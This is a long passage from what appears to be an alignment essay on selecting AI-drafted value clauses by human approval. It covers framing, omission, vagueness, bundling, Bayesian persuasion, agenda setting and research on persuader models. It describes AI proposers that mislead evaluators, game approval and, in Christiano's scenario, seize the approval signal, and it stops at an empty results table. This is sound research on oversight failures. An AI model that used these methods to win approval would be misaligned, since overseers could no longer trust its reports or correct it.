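The same commenter noted that Armstrong's case would be stronger if a "random acceptable world" meant one that people might plausibly bring about, because human purposes would already have shaped such a world in ways the inspection criteria leave out. A base drafter that learned from human writing has a similar advantage. Its ordinary clauses reflect many things that people care about but would not think to check, and strong selection can lose those things.

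Years later, a reader asked Armstrong whether his argument was really a warning against naive optimisation, which people could avoid by carefully modelling their uncertainty about their own values. He largely agreed, but thought some pressure against optimising might still be useful.

### The image that most excites a classifier

One can test the claim on a simpler judge, an image classifier, by searching for the image it scores as most cat-like and seeing whether people recognise a cat. If they do, perhaps the most approved proposal would also be good. In practice, such images often look like distorted cats with extra faces and eyes.

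*An attempt at understanding the differences between the representations* (2016), a student project from MIT, includes an image made by Nguyen and colleagues that their classifier labelled a car wheel with at least 99% confidence, though the student would not have called it one. When the student photographed the image off a computer screen, a phone app with a completely different neural network also identified a car wheel, despite the glare and the changed angle. Similarly, a misleading explanation that fools one panel might also fool a second.

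Programs that generate faces usually produce normal-looking ones because they draw typical faces rather than search for the face with the highest possible score. They resemble a base drafter before any selection, so their results don't count against the argument about very strong search. A model can represent what people value well and still give its highest score to something people would hate.

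The evidence is weaker for human judges. People who search for these images try huge numbers of variants or use the network's internal calculations. Both methods are feasible with a reward model that imitates a human panel, but not with the panel itself.

### Christiano's defence of maximising approval

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues in *In defense of maximization* that maximising approval is probably tolerable. He imagines an AI that takes a long series of actions, a small fraction of which a human overseer reviews before they happen. The AI always chooses the action she would approve of most if she reviewed it. He recognises that the top-rated action might be one she misunderstands, or one that comes with an argument exploiting her weaknesses. In an extreme case, merely viewing the proposal could compromise her computer and give the AI control of the approval signal.

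Christiano is less worried than this might suggest, partly because the overseer approves actions instead of outcomes. An AI that maximised the number of smiling faces might wire people's mouths into smiles, but an AI that maximises approval of its actions would have to get the overseer to approve the wiring. It could still mislead or attack her, but he thinks these dangers are easier to deal with than all the possible ways of producing a deceptive outcome.

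The overseer also has help from equally capable AI systems, which can look for misunderstandings, raise the strongest objections, or argue for a rival proposal while she moderates. Slightly weaker systems can examine the approval process in advance, which matters most for flaws that would do irreversible damage before anyone could fix them.

The overseer can also approve or disapprove of the AI's internal steps, and she would try not to approve of a step that looks for ways to fool her. Approval can't govern every level, since something has to choose the steps, but Christiano suggests that the process could end in routines weaker than the overseer. He thinks the biggest open question is whether approval can organise an AI's internal behaviour in this way. He had no credible concrete scenario in which maximisation seemed especially problematic, but he would still prefer systems that don't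 use their ingenuity to exploit their users.

Christiano, whose earlier proposal had partly inspired Armstrong's post, had also replied to it that it was unclear why the search should be more powerful than the evaluation. Armstrong answered that a powerful search requires only a powerful AI, while an excellent evaluation requires people to have more or less solved how to specify what they value.

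### What carries over to a single vote on values

Christiano's overseer can tolerate some mistakes because she sees many actions. Suppose she reviews ten misleading actions and has an independent 50% chance of recognising each. She will miss all ten only about one time in a thousand, and after catching one she can correct the AI. If a panel with the same skill votes once on a misleading draft clause, it will accept the clause half the time, and the clause may then influence a model's behaviour in every later conversation.

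The distinction between actions and outcomes does little to protect the panel. Accepting a draft is an action, but to judge the draft the panel has to predict its consequences across many cases, much as Armstrong's inspectors do. Value drafts win undeserved approval mainly through misunderstanding and arguments that exploit human weaknesses, which are the dangers that remain in Christiano's account.

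Help for the overseer applies much better to value proposals. People can scrutinise one clause far more closely than each of a million routine actions, and an AI critic could bring up the woman with the check-ups when no one on the panel thinks of her. But if the developer also selects drafts for getting past the critic, the critic becomes one more check for the search to satisfy. A critic trained on the same ratings as the proposer may also miss the same problems.

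Having people approve a proposer's internal steps would help if it plans to mislead, provided that they can follow its reasoning. They could object when it tries to work out which cases the panel tends to forget. But best-of-n can favour a misleading explanation without any such step, since the base drafter may leave out the woman by chance. An overseer who checked how the drafter wrote each explanation would find nothing to reject. The overseer would have to object instead to the developer's rule of keeping the most popular explanation, which the panel could vote on before seeing any drafts.

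## Wording, omission, vagueness and bundling

Wording, omission, vagueness and bundling can each raise approval of a draft without improving it, as small changes to the override clause show. The clause first read, "The assistant may decline or delay a request that would seriously damage the user's long-term wellbeing."

### Wording

Suppose an assistant applied this clause to 100 requests in a trial, and reviewers later found that 90 of them would have caused serious damage. The explanation given to the panel could describe the assistant as right 90% of the time or as wrong 10% of the time. The clause and the facts are the same either way, so if the first wording gets more votes than the second, the difference comes from *P*, apart from chance.

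Psychologists call this kind of rewording equivalency framing. In the best-known experiment, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, participants chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. About 75% chose the certain option, as Kühberger (2023) recounts in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*. Other participants read the same outcomes described as deaths. Under the first programme, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. About 75% of this group chose the gamble.

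Tversky and Kahneman explained such results with prospect theory. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life counts for a little less as the numbers grow. In a formula they later fitted to people's choices, a gain of *x* is worth *x*^0.88. Saving 200 people is then worth 106, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth only 93, so the certain option wins. Losses follow the same curve but count 2.25 times as much. The certain death of 400 people is worth −439 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is worth −418, so the gamble wins. (These figures leave out the theory's adjustments to the probabilities.)

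An explanation of a value proposal can also set the reference point for judging it. The override clause reduces the user's control compared with an assistant that always obeys, but it offers protection compared with the harm that might otherwise follow.

Later studies found a smaller effect than the original gap of about 50 percentage points, but a reliable one. In a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies that Kühberger co-wrote, 63% of participants chose the certain option when it was described as lives saved and 41% when it was described as deaths. DeKay and colleagues varied the subject, numbers, probabilities and layout, and still found an average gap of about 26 points. The effect was 0.60 standard deviations in *Many Labs*, a large replication project, and 0.69 in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*. If a panel decides by majority, a shift from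 41% to 63% changes the result.

The trial figures for the override clause more closely resemble another experiment. *Replication Rate, Framing, and Format Affect Attitudes and Decisions about Science Claims* asked people to choose between two drugs after reading a replication rate, which is how often repeated studies confirm a finding. When the rate was 92%, positive wording led 93% of participants to favour one of the drugs, but negative wording led only 42% to do so. Giving the rate as "2 of 5" instead of a percentage did not remove the effect.

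Other kinds of reframing work less well. Messages that stress the benefits of doing something persuade people about as well as messages that stress the disadvantages of not doing it (the difference is around 0.1 standard deviations). In a meta-analysis of food studies, positive wording had a large effect on attitudes (0.82) and almost none on intentions (0.05). These findings are only mildly reassuring for value proposals, because voting on a draft is more like expressing an attitude than planning to act.

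Choosing careful approvers may not help much. Kühberger found no consistent link between people's thinking styles and their susceptibility to framing, and skill with numbers made little difference. Some studies did find smaller effects when people had to deliberate. Describing both the gains and the losses looks more promising. When the political scientist James Druckman told participants that "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die", the framing effect disappeared. For the override clause, this would mean explaining that the assistant was right in 90 cases and wrong in 10.

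Many changes of wording also change the meaning slightly. A proposer could replace "decline or delay" with "offer a protective pause", which sounds kinder but also suggests, without promising, that the assistant will eventually comply. *Euphemisms modulate the neural processing of norm violations* (2026) describes euphemisms as expressions that soften people's evaluations while preserving the core facts. But *“Special needs” is an ineffective euphemism* tested a commonly used euphemism and found that it didn't work. Selecting on approval would filter out the euphemisms that fail, so the ones that reach the panel would be more effective than euphemisms in general.

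### Omission

The one-sided explanation that leaves out the woman and her check-ups is an example of what researchers call emphasis framing. Another example is presenting government help for the poor only as a humanitarian act or only as a public expense.

The clause itself can also leave things out. The first version doesn't require the assistant to tell the user about a delay, and it gives her no way to overrule one. A reader deciding whether she agrees with what the clause says may not notice either omission.

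Drafting models tend to leave out what their instructions don't mention. In *Can AI agents make law?* (Ricaud and Galushko, 2026), language models drafted constitutions for an imaginary nation of AI agents in a virtual world. In each of 40 sessions, one model played every member of a small assembly, including an idealist, a pragmatist, a libertarian, a communitarian, an expert on digital rights and a neutral secretary. Half the sessions also had an authoritarian member. The debaters wrote proposals separately, reacted to an anonymous list of the pooled proposals, and gave final arguments. The secretary then drafted the constitution, and the debaters voted on each numbered point.

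The instructions required the assembly to cover the rights of AI agents, protections for vulnerable groups, obligations and red lines, but did not call for provisions about humans. Such provisions appeared in only 13 of the 40 sessions and made up 33 of the 627 clauses. Two of the six model families, Gemini and Mistral, produced 27 of those 33.

In 20 of the 40 sessions, humans could not enter the virtual world, so leaving them out of the constitution was reasonable. In the 20 sessions where humans could enter, 11 constitutions still had no provisions about them. Mentioning human access in the scenario may have helped a little, since 9 of these constitutions included humans, compared with 4 in the sessions without human access, but that difference could easily be chance. Ricaud and Galushko conclude that human accountability "has to be written into the brief".

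The arbitrary order in which the debaters spoke also influenced the drafts. The software ran them alphabetically by file name, so the digital rights expert went first in every session. That expert supplied 36% of the clauses whose origin the researchers could trace, compared with about 15% for each of the other regular debaters.

No human approved these constitutions, so the study shows how omissions arise but not that approval rewards them. But the voting procedure was unlikely to correct omissions, because the debaters voted only on points already in the text. A human panel that votes clause by clause would have the same problem.

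Suppose the brief for the override clause requires only a rule that protects users from serious harm. The base drafter may then write the first version. If the brief also requires the drafter to say how users can object, the drafter might add, "The assistant must tell the user at once and comply if she confirms her request." This probably improves the clause, but it also reminds the panel that the assistant could be wrong. If that reminder reduces the clause's votes, selection will keep the shorter version.

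### Vagueness

On a panel of ten, five members might want the assistant to warn the woman with the check-ups once and then comply, while the other five want it to refuse. A clause that clearly requires either response gets five votes. A clause saying that the assistant should "support what the user truly wants" could get all ten, because each member can assume it means the response they prefer. Whatever a model trained on that clause does when the woman makes her request, half of the panel will have approved behaviour they would have voted against.

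Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, developed a rubric that scores how specific and well argued a statement is, separately from how many people support it. Under this rubric, an ambiguous statement such as "the wage should be fair" should score low, even though it may be popular. A valid policy statement receives 0 to 3 points for specificity, 0 to 2 for justification, and 0 or 1 for acknowledging other perspectives. The overall score is the average of the three after each is divided by its maximum. Invalid statements get 0.

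Applied to three versions of the override clause, the rubric gives roughly these scores:

| Version | Specificity | Justification | Other perspectives | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The assistant should always do what is best for the user." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "The assistant may decline or delay a request that would seriously damage the user's long-term wellbeing." | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| "The assistant may delay a request for up to 24 hours if it would probably cause lasting injury. It must explain why and comply if the user repeats the request, because people can act rashly in a crisis but the decision is theirs." | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 |

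The rubric measures whether a clause contains enough information for people to judge it, so its score is not the same as *V*. A clause that let the assistant refuse any request for a month could also score 1.00 if it included precise conditions, a reason and a concession to critics.

*Agora* is a platform for practising consensus-finding. In an experiment, 44 university students wrote and revised policies on the minimum wage and on whether companies should prefer domestic applicants. A language model estimated how strongly each of 90 previously interviewed people would support a policy. The students tried to raise the total by hand, as a proposer does when it revises a draft for approval, and those whose proposals won the most support received a $50 bonus. One group could hear the interviewees explain their views, while the other saw only how support was distributed.

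Both groups began near 50% predicted support and reached about 70% to 75%, but statements from the group that could not hear the reasons scored lower on average (0.35 compared with 0.46). The overall difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and most of it came from scores for acknowledging other perspectives. Specificity scores were almost equal, at 1.57 and 1.68 out of 3. The experiment therefore shows that statements of different quality can win similar support, but not that vaguer statements win more support.

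The evidence about vagueness comes mainly from interviews with 12 of the students. One student, who had not heard the reasons, tried to sound neutral by "adding more and more words that kind of mask the meaning". Another, who had heard them, concluded that saying less seemed to work better. A third added a subsidy for small businesses to answer a specific concern, but the predicted support did not change. These students were responding to a model's predictions, which matched the interviewees' earlier votes on the original policies 82% of the time. Real voters might respond to a subsidy that did not change the predictions, or object to wording that did not lower them.

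Vague wording can also look precise. Of the 86 clauses on shutting down an AI agent in the constitutions that Ricaud and Galushko collected, 27 required "due process" or something similar without naming anyone to carry it out. Only 18 specified who could end an agent. This may be partly because the secretary had to compress the whole debate into a few short articles. An override clause that allowed a delay "after fair consideration of the user's autonomy" would likewise sound like a safeguard without specifying who considers what, or what happens if the user disagrees.

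Broad language is sometimes the better choice, since nobody can list every harmful request in advance and a detailed rule may fit unexpected cases badly. A panel that knowingly leaves such cases to the model's judgement gives well-informed approval, because its members understand that the model may not decide as they would. In the split panel, by contrast, each member approves only because she believes the clause already settles the matter her way.

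### Bundling

People often vote on a whole document, and their verdict on it can differ from their verdicts on its parts. Bell and colleagues found such a difference when they compared the ten principles from Grounded Constitutional AI with ten from Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method that infers principles from people's choices between responses without using their written reasons.

Of 51 people who saw both lists, 41 personally preferred the grounded constitution and 10 preferred the other. When they chose a constitution to govern AI for the US population, the split was 40 to 10 with one tie. Another 50 people each rated six individual principles, three from each list, on a five-point scale. Their average agreement was 4.44 for the grounded principles and 4.57 for the others, a difference within the margin of error.

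These raters also scored each principle on seven qualities. The paper's text reports a significant difference on only one, but its table shows two differences whose intervals exclude zero. The rival principles scored higher on both, by 0.25 (± 0.18) on fairness and by 0.18 (± 0.17) on faithfulness, meaning resistance to distortion. With so many comparisons, the faithfulness result could easily be chance.

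Bell and colleagues conclude that the composition of a constitution affects its approval beyond the appeal of its individual principles. The grounded list covered more than its rival, so its advantage may not be due to packaging alone. Nearly all of the rival's principles concern style, such as clear structure, detailed answers and engaging language. None mentions false information, harm or bias, all of which the grounded list addresses. Wanting a constitution to address these matters is a legitimate reason to prefer it, and one that would still hold after further study.

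The participants' explanations support this account. Factual accuracy came up in 19 of the 51 explanations of personal preference and in 18 of those about governing AI. According to the paper, all 70 responses that mentioned valuing safety, ethics or fairness favoured the grounded constitution. The paper's counts for these three themes add up to only 48, so the figure of 70 is doubtful, but the preference for the grounded constitution is clear.

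Rating principles one at a time doesn't measure how much of what a reader values is covered by the whole list. A person who reads "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer" on its own has little reason to object, and can't tell that several other principles on the same list repeat it. Suppose a reader values good style at 4 points and protection from harm at 4. A list that covers both is worth 8 to her and a list that covers only style is worth 4, however many principles it has, but she might give every principle on both lists the same rating.

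Some of the single ratings were also odd. "Directly answer the user's specific request" scored 4.8 for fairness, while "Act impartially and without bias, upholding ethical standards in its behavior" scored 3.79. Only about 15 people rated each principle, but the definition they received may explain part of the gap. They had to judge whether the principle treats everyone equally, which a rule about answering questions does almost automatically. The phrase "ethical standards" leaves readers wondering whose standards it means.

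The two lists also led to different behaviour. Bell and colleagues trained one copy of a small language model, Mistral-7B, on each constitution and gave both copies 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. They found that 11% of answers from the model trained on the grounded constitution contained harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 37% from the other model. The researchers classified the answers themselves, so there may be some bias, but a gap this large suggests that the people who chose the grounded list for its ethics were responding to a real difference in *V*. Overall, the surveys are better evidence that coverage is valuable than that packaging is a persuasive trick.

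Bundling can still get an unpopular clause through a vote. Suppose a constitution combines the override clause with nine popular clauses on topics like honesty and privacy. A panel member values each popular clause at 1 point and the override clause at −3. She would reject the override clause on its own, but the package is worth 6 points to her, so she votes for it. A proposer that selects packages for approval could learn to bundle the clauses its developer wants with ones people like.

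The panel member may understand exactly what the override clause does and still correctly judge the package to be better than nothing. *P* for the package is then zero. The developer makes a mistake if it later cites the vote as evidence that people support the override clause.

Voting on every clause separately would prevent that mistake but could cause others, because some provisions depend on each other. If the panel approved the assistant's power to delay requests but rejected its duty to comply when the user repeats them, the result could be worse than accepting or rejecting both. The panel could instead compare the whole package with a version without the override clause and everything that depends on it. The panel member above would give that version 9 points and the whole package 6.

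## How much a proposer who never lies can gain

A proposer can reword, omit, blur and bundle without saying anything false. Suppose a developer strictly enforces honesty and the panel reasons perfectly. Economists and political scientists have worked out how much an interested party can still gain under these conditions. Models of disclosure cover the facts the party withholds, models of Bayesian persuasion cover the tests it chooses to run, and models of agenda setting cover the options it puts to a vote.

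### Disclosure

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist who sells boxes of apples and may withhold information about their contents but may not lie. Buyers can see that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the number. If he says that there are at least six, they conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. He therefore does best to state the exact number.

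By the same reasoning, the panel can learn bad news about a value proposal that the proposer would rather hide. Suppose the proposer has tried the override clause on many hard cases, and the panel thinks success rates of 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% are equally likely. If proposers always kept quiet, the panel would expect the average, 60%, so a proposer with 80% or 100% would publish its result. Silence would then mean 20%, 40% or 60%, which average 40%, so a proposer with 60% would publish too. The average for silence would then fall to 30%, so a proposer with 40% would also publish, and the panel would take silence to mean 20%.

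Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves this for a salesman with any number of facts about his product. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of the product than the full facts would. A rational buyer's estimates are right on average, so if none are too low, none can be too high either. Every report must therefore leave the buyer with the estimate that the full facts would have produced.

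The proof assumes the buyer can tell whether the salesman has reported everything he knows. Suppose instead that half of all proposers have run no trial, and the panel can't tell which ones. Proposers whose trials showed a success rate of 60% or more still publish, while those with 20% or 40% stay silent. Because a silent proposer may have run no trial, the panel expects a success rate of about 51% from one. A proposer with the worst result, 20%, therefore gains about 31 percentage points by staying silent.

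Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those he heard. Similarly, if a panel had time for only three cases out of a hundred, the proposer would show it the three that the clause handled best. The panel could allow for this selection and still learn very little, because the proposer could show the same three cases for a clause that handled 95 well and for one that handled only 3 well.

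The argument fails more completely when approvers don't know what is missing. A panel member who has never thought about users like the woman with the check-ups can't fault the proposer for leaving her out. Li, Peitz and Zhao model a firm whose product contains a possibly harmful ingredient that some consumers have never heard of. The firm can disclose the amount, just mention the ingredient, or stay silent. It is less likely to advertise the information when its product is bad and when few consumers already know about the ingredient.

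Some claims are also too vague to check. Grossman mentions a doctor whose research on ulcers would take years of medical training to explain. He could call himself the best ulcer doctor in the world, but nobody could verify it. A proposer's claim that the override clause "respects what users truly want" has the same defect, and a rule against false statements won't prevent it.

Grossman shows that a warranty can substitute for disclosure when quality is hard to verify but breakdowns are easy to observe, because buyers become suspicious of a seller who offers less than a full warranty. A developer could similarly promise to suspend the override clause if more than 1% of the users whose requests it delays complain. This promise would reveal something about the clause only if the developer would lose something by suspending it. A proposer that earns its reward on the day of the vote loses nothing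 from a later suspension, so it can make the promise however bad the clause is.

### Bayesian persuasion

Even if the panel sees every test result, the proposer may have chosen the test. Suppose the proposer submits 100 drafts, 30 of them good, and the panel approves any draft it considers at least 50% likely to be good. If the panel learns nothing about individual drafts, it gives each a 30% chance of being good and rejects them all. If it learns which drafts are good, it approves those 30.

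The proposer can do better with a policy of recommending every good draft and a fraction *x* of the bad ones. It then recommends 30 + 70*x* drafts, and the chance that a recommended draft is good is

30 / (30 + 70*x*).

The panel follows the recommendations as long as the probability that a recommended draft is good is at least 1/2, so 70*x* can be at most 30 and *x* at most 3/7. At that limit the proposer recommends 30 good drafts and 30 bad ones, and the panel approves all 60. It also learns for certain that the other 40 are bad. The false approval rate, the share of bad drafts that the panel approves, is 43%.

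*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor trying to persuade a judge to convict. The law requires the prosecutor to report the full outcome of his investigation but lets him decide whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order. The judge convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions.

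For value drafts, the recommendation could be a test result. The proposer might choose a set of trial cases that every good clause passes and that 3 in 7 bad clauses also pass, perhaps because the set includes hardly anyone like the woman with the check-ups. It could publish the set with its pass rates and truthfully report every result.

Honest information can't raise a rational panel's average confidence. Here 60 drafts at 50% and 40 at 0% average 30%, which is where the panel began. The proposer gains because the vote is yes or no. At 30% confidence, the panel would have rejected all 100 drafts, so raising its confidence in 60 of them to 50% gets those approved, and lowering its confidence in the other 40 loses no approvals. If the panel instead rated each draft in proportion to its confidence, no truthful policy could change the average rating.

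Kamenica and Gentzkow generalise this with a graph of the proposer's expected pay-off against the panel's confidence. In the example, the pay-off is 0 below 50% confidence and 1 from 50% upwards. The lowest concave curve that never falls below the graph shows the most the proposer can achieve. This curve rises in a straight line from 0 at 0% confidence to 1 at 50%, then stays flat. Its height at 30% is 0.6, which is the highest expected pay-off the proposer can achieve at that confidence.

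The panel gets none of the benefit. If it rejected every draft unread, it would be right about 70 of them. By following the recommendations, it rightly approves 30 and rightly rejects 40, which is again 70.

A stricter panel approves fewer bad drafts. If a draft has a prior chance *p* of being good and the panel requires confidence *t*, higher than *p*, the proposer can get a share *p*/*t* of its drafts approved, and a fraction 1 − *t* of the approved drafts will be bad.

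| Confidence required | Drafts approved out of 100 | Bad drafts among them | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 43% |
| 75% | 40 | 10 | 14% |
| 90% | 33 | 3 | 5% |

A panel that would accept a draft with a 50% chance of being good should commit in advance to requiring 90%. The proposer then has to use a much more discriminating test, and the panel decides about 97 of the 100 drafts correctly instead of 70. The commitment has to be firm, because someone will eventually offer the panel a draft that is 60% likely to be good, and rejecting it will look foolish.

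The model assumes that the panel knows the proposer's policy and that the proposer can't change it or distort the results afterwards. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this fits clinical trials, whose designs researchers have to register before they enrol anyone. Letting the proposer withhold results matters less. If it can't forge them and the panel knows which test it ran, the outcome is the same, because the panel can infer a withheld result from the proposer's silence, as with the apple seller. Disclosure therefore reveals a test's results without affecting which test the proposer chose. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other way of communicating with a rational receiver would gain the sender more, so 60 approvals is the most the proposer can get from a rational panel.

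A proposer has to know the panel's prior to calculate the 3/7. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies an inexperienced prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. The share of guilty defendants could be as low as 20%, if those convicted were only just likely enough to be guilty and everyone else was certainly innocent, or as high as nearly 70%, if those convicted were certainly guilty and everyone else fell just short of the threshold for conviction. A drafting loop may not need the calculation, because a developer who tries many kinds of test and keeps those that lead to the most approvals will drift towards the best policy.

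Another difficulty is that the model needs a complete list of the ways the world could be. One contributor to a discussion of *Bayesian Persuasion*, an economist's forum post relating the model to persuasive AI, expected that drawing up such a list would be practically impossible in most cases. Listing "good" and "bad" is easy, but a panel can't assign a probability to a problem with the override clause that none of its members has imagined.

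### Language models trained as persuaders

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, built environments on this theory in which one language model, the sender, tries to persuade another, the receiver, of a claim. They took the claims from four collections of human debates and arguments. The receiver gives its position on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", and the sender's score is the number of points it moves the receiver. The sender writes either one message or three in succession, and the receiver responds to each.

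On 475 test items, with Llama-3.1-8B as the receiver, DeepSeek-R1 was the best sender. It gained an average of 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 with three, the latter being about a fifth of the scale's range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 0.14 and 1.04, and GPT-4o gained 0.06 and 0.62. All seven senders gained more on average with three messages than with one, and the strongest models benefited most from the extra messages. This is worrying for a process in which a panel explains its objections and the proposer resubmits.

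Cheng and You then trained a much smaller sender, with 3 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on about 2,700 items. The reward was the sender's persuasion gain, and Llama-3.1-8B was the only receiver during training. They tested the result on two other receivers as well. These are the average gains for one of the two training algorithms they used:

| Receiver | One message, before and after training | Three messages, before and after training |
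|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 → 0.03 | 0.21 → 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.21 → 1.45 | 1.34 → 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.61 → 0.71 | 0.80 → 0.86 |

The improvement carried over to receivers the sender had not encountered in training, so it had learned more than the quirks of one model. But the gains from training were small compared with the differences between receivers. The untrained sender moved Mistral-7B further with one message than the trained sender moved Llama-3.1-8B with three.

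It is unclear how much of this is Bayesian persuasion in the strict sense. A rational receiver would know that the sender always argues for the claim and would discount its messages. If such a receiver chose the point on the scale nearest to its expected position, a sender could exploit the rounding to gain at most one point. DeepSeek-R1's average of 1.27 is higher, so either the receiver's initial opinions were too negative or, more probably, it didn't discount the messages enough.

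Cheng and You describe their framework as truthful persuasion, and the strategies they found most often in the messages were evidence, credibility and impact. However, the reward depends only on the receiver's final opinion, so a falsehood earns the same reward as a fact if it is equally convincing. The 45 human participants read 149 transcripts and judged whether the receiver's changes of mind were reasonable in direction and size, but the model did not try to persuade them. The results show that developers can train a model to be more persuasive by rewarding it for a receiver's approval, but not how far such a model would sway a human panel.

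### Agenda setting

A proposer can gain even when the panel knows everything about the draft. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses a public body, such as a school board, that puts a budget to a referendum. The body wants to spend as much as possible and knows what the voters want. Voters can only accept or reject its figure, and if they reject it, spending reverts to a level fixed by law.

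Suppose a line from 0 to 10 shows how far an assistant may go in overriding users. At 0 it always obeys, and at 10 it may refuse anything it judges harmful. The approver would like 4, the proposer would like 9, and the current rule is at 2. The approver dislikes distance in either direction equally, so she accepts anything from 2 to 6, the range at least as close to 4 as the current rule. The proposer offers 6. The approver accepts because the model assumes that people vote yes when indifferent, and she is no better off than before.

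If the status quo is at 0 instead, she accepts anything up to 8, and the proposer offers 8. In general, with a status quo *q* below her ideal of 4, the highest offer she accepts is 8 − *q*, so the proposer can demand more when the status quo is worse for her. If the status quo is already at 4 or above, she accepts nothing higher, and the proposer cannot gain by changing it.

Romer and Rosenthal conclude from this that, paradoxically, most voters may be better off if the public body can impose some taxes without asking them. When every tax needs their approval, a no vote means no public service at all, and the body can use that threat to pass an inflated budget. They suggest Oregon's school districts as a test. Each district could spend up to a legal limit without a vote, and the limit grew by 6% a year from a base related to its spending in 1916. If the model is right, a district that was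 frugal in 1916 could get a larger budget approved decades later.

The proposer's advantage in this model comes entirely from deciding which options the approver can choose from. Nobody misunderstands anything, and the approver would still vote for the offer of 6 if she studied it for another week, so the persuasion component *P* is zero.

The model covers a single vote. When the options lie on a single line, a second vote wouldn't help the proposer, because once the rule is at 6 the approver accepts nothing higher. A panel that decides by majority on several matters at once is more vulnerable. Suppose three members value the present rules at 4 points each, and whatever they lose goes to the proposer. A proposal worth 5, 5 and 0 to them passes two to one. The first and third members then vote for a proposal worth 6, 0 and 1, and the second and third vote for one worth 0, 1 and 2. After three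 honest proposals, the panel has 3 of its original 12 points.

In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) show that a proposer can obtain its favourite outcome even when voters anticipate its later proposals and it can't commit to them in advance. This holds for any initial status quo, whenever preferences satisfy a condition common in problems with many possible policies.

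Rosenthal himself writes in *The Setter Model* that the original model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". Real voters are often unsure what a proposal would do and what its sponsor wants. Lupia (1992) adds both kinds of uncertainty to the model, along with credible endorsements. A statement on the override clause from a patients' group with well-known views could help a panel member judge where the clause lies on the line.

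### What an honesty rule leaves open

Agenda setting requires a proposer with a goal besides approval. A system trained only to win votes has no ideal point at 9, and it would offer the approver her favourite, 4. The model applies when the developer, or someone else with influence over the drafts, has a stake in the content, for instance because a more restrictive assistant reduces the risk of lawsuits. Such a developer is often better placed than Romer and Rosenthal's public body, since it can choose both the draft and what happens if the panel rejects it. If it announces that the assistant will obey every request unless the panel approves a new rule, it moves the status quo from 2 to 0 and the best acceptable offer from 6 to 8. But AI drafts are cheap to produce, and a panel that can keep asking for another one, or commission one from a rival proposer, isn't facing a take-it-or-leave-it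 offer.

Even a proposer that cares only about votes benefits from withholding facts and choosing convenient tests. Disclosure protects the panel only if the panel knows what to ask. If every draft must answer a standard list of questions, and the developer logs every trial the proposer ran, the panel has reason to be suspicious of a blank answer. It has no such protection on questions missing from the list.

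The least realistic assumption is that the panel reasons perfectly. People vote differently when the same facts are described as gains rather than losses, which a rational receiver wouldn't do. With a human panel, an honest proposer could therefore exceed the ceiling of 60 approvals through wording alone.

An honesty rule is still worth having, but its effect depends on whether the panel would trust a proposer that could lie. If the panel believed every recommendation, a proposer free to lie could get all 70 bad drafts approved, and the rule would cut that to 30. If the panel ignored recommendations from a proposer that might be lying, it would approve nothing without the rule. The rule would make the recommendations credible, and the panel would then approve 30 good drafts and 30 bad ones.

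Training on human approval can encourage a proposer to invent trial results, which the rule against lying forbids. But the proposer can still present only the three best cases of a hundred or choose a test that bad clauses often pass, and a developer can still attach an unattractive fallback to a no vote. In the example, taking the choice of test away from the proposer would accomplish more. If an independent tester could tell good drafts from bad perfectly, the panel would approve 30 drafts instead of 60, all of them good.

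## What models learn when they are trained on human approval

A proposer trained on approval may learn to write better clauses, explain them more clearly, or hide their faults, since each of these raises the reward. Researchers can tell them apart only on tasks where they can measure quality separately from approval. Gao and colleagues could not measure it separately, because they used a reward model in place of people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used real people and questions with known answers. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually means training against a reward model.

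### More approval without more correct answers

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The oracle reward, which corresponds to *V*, measures whether an output is correct. The human reward, which corresponds to *A*, is the verdict of an evaluator with limited time. The training reward is an automatic substitute for the human reward that is practical to compute thousands of times.

In the question-answering task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every benchmark test for that program (34 on average).

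The researchers used two reward models for question answering. The task-specific model was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the general model was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. There were too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the benchmark's two easiest tests. This reward correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as different people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

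The researchers then paid people to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. For question answering, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. For programming, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program, could run their own tests, and earned up to $9 per verdict.

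| Training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
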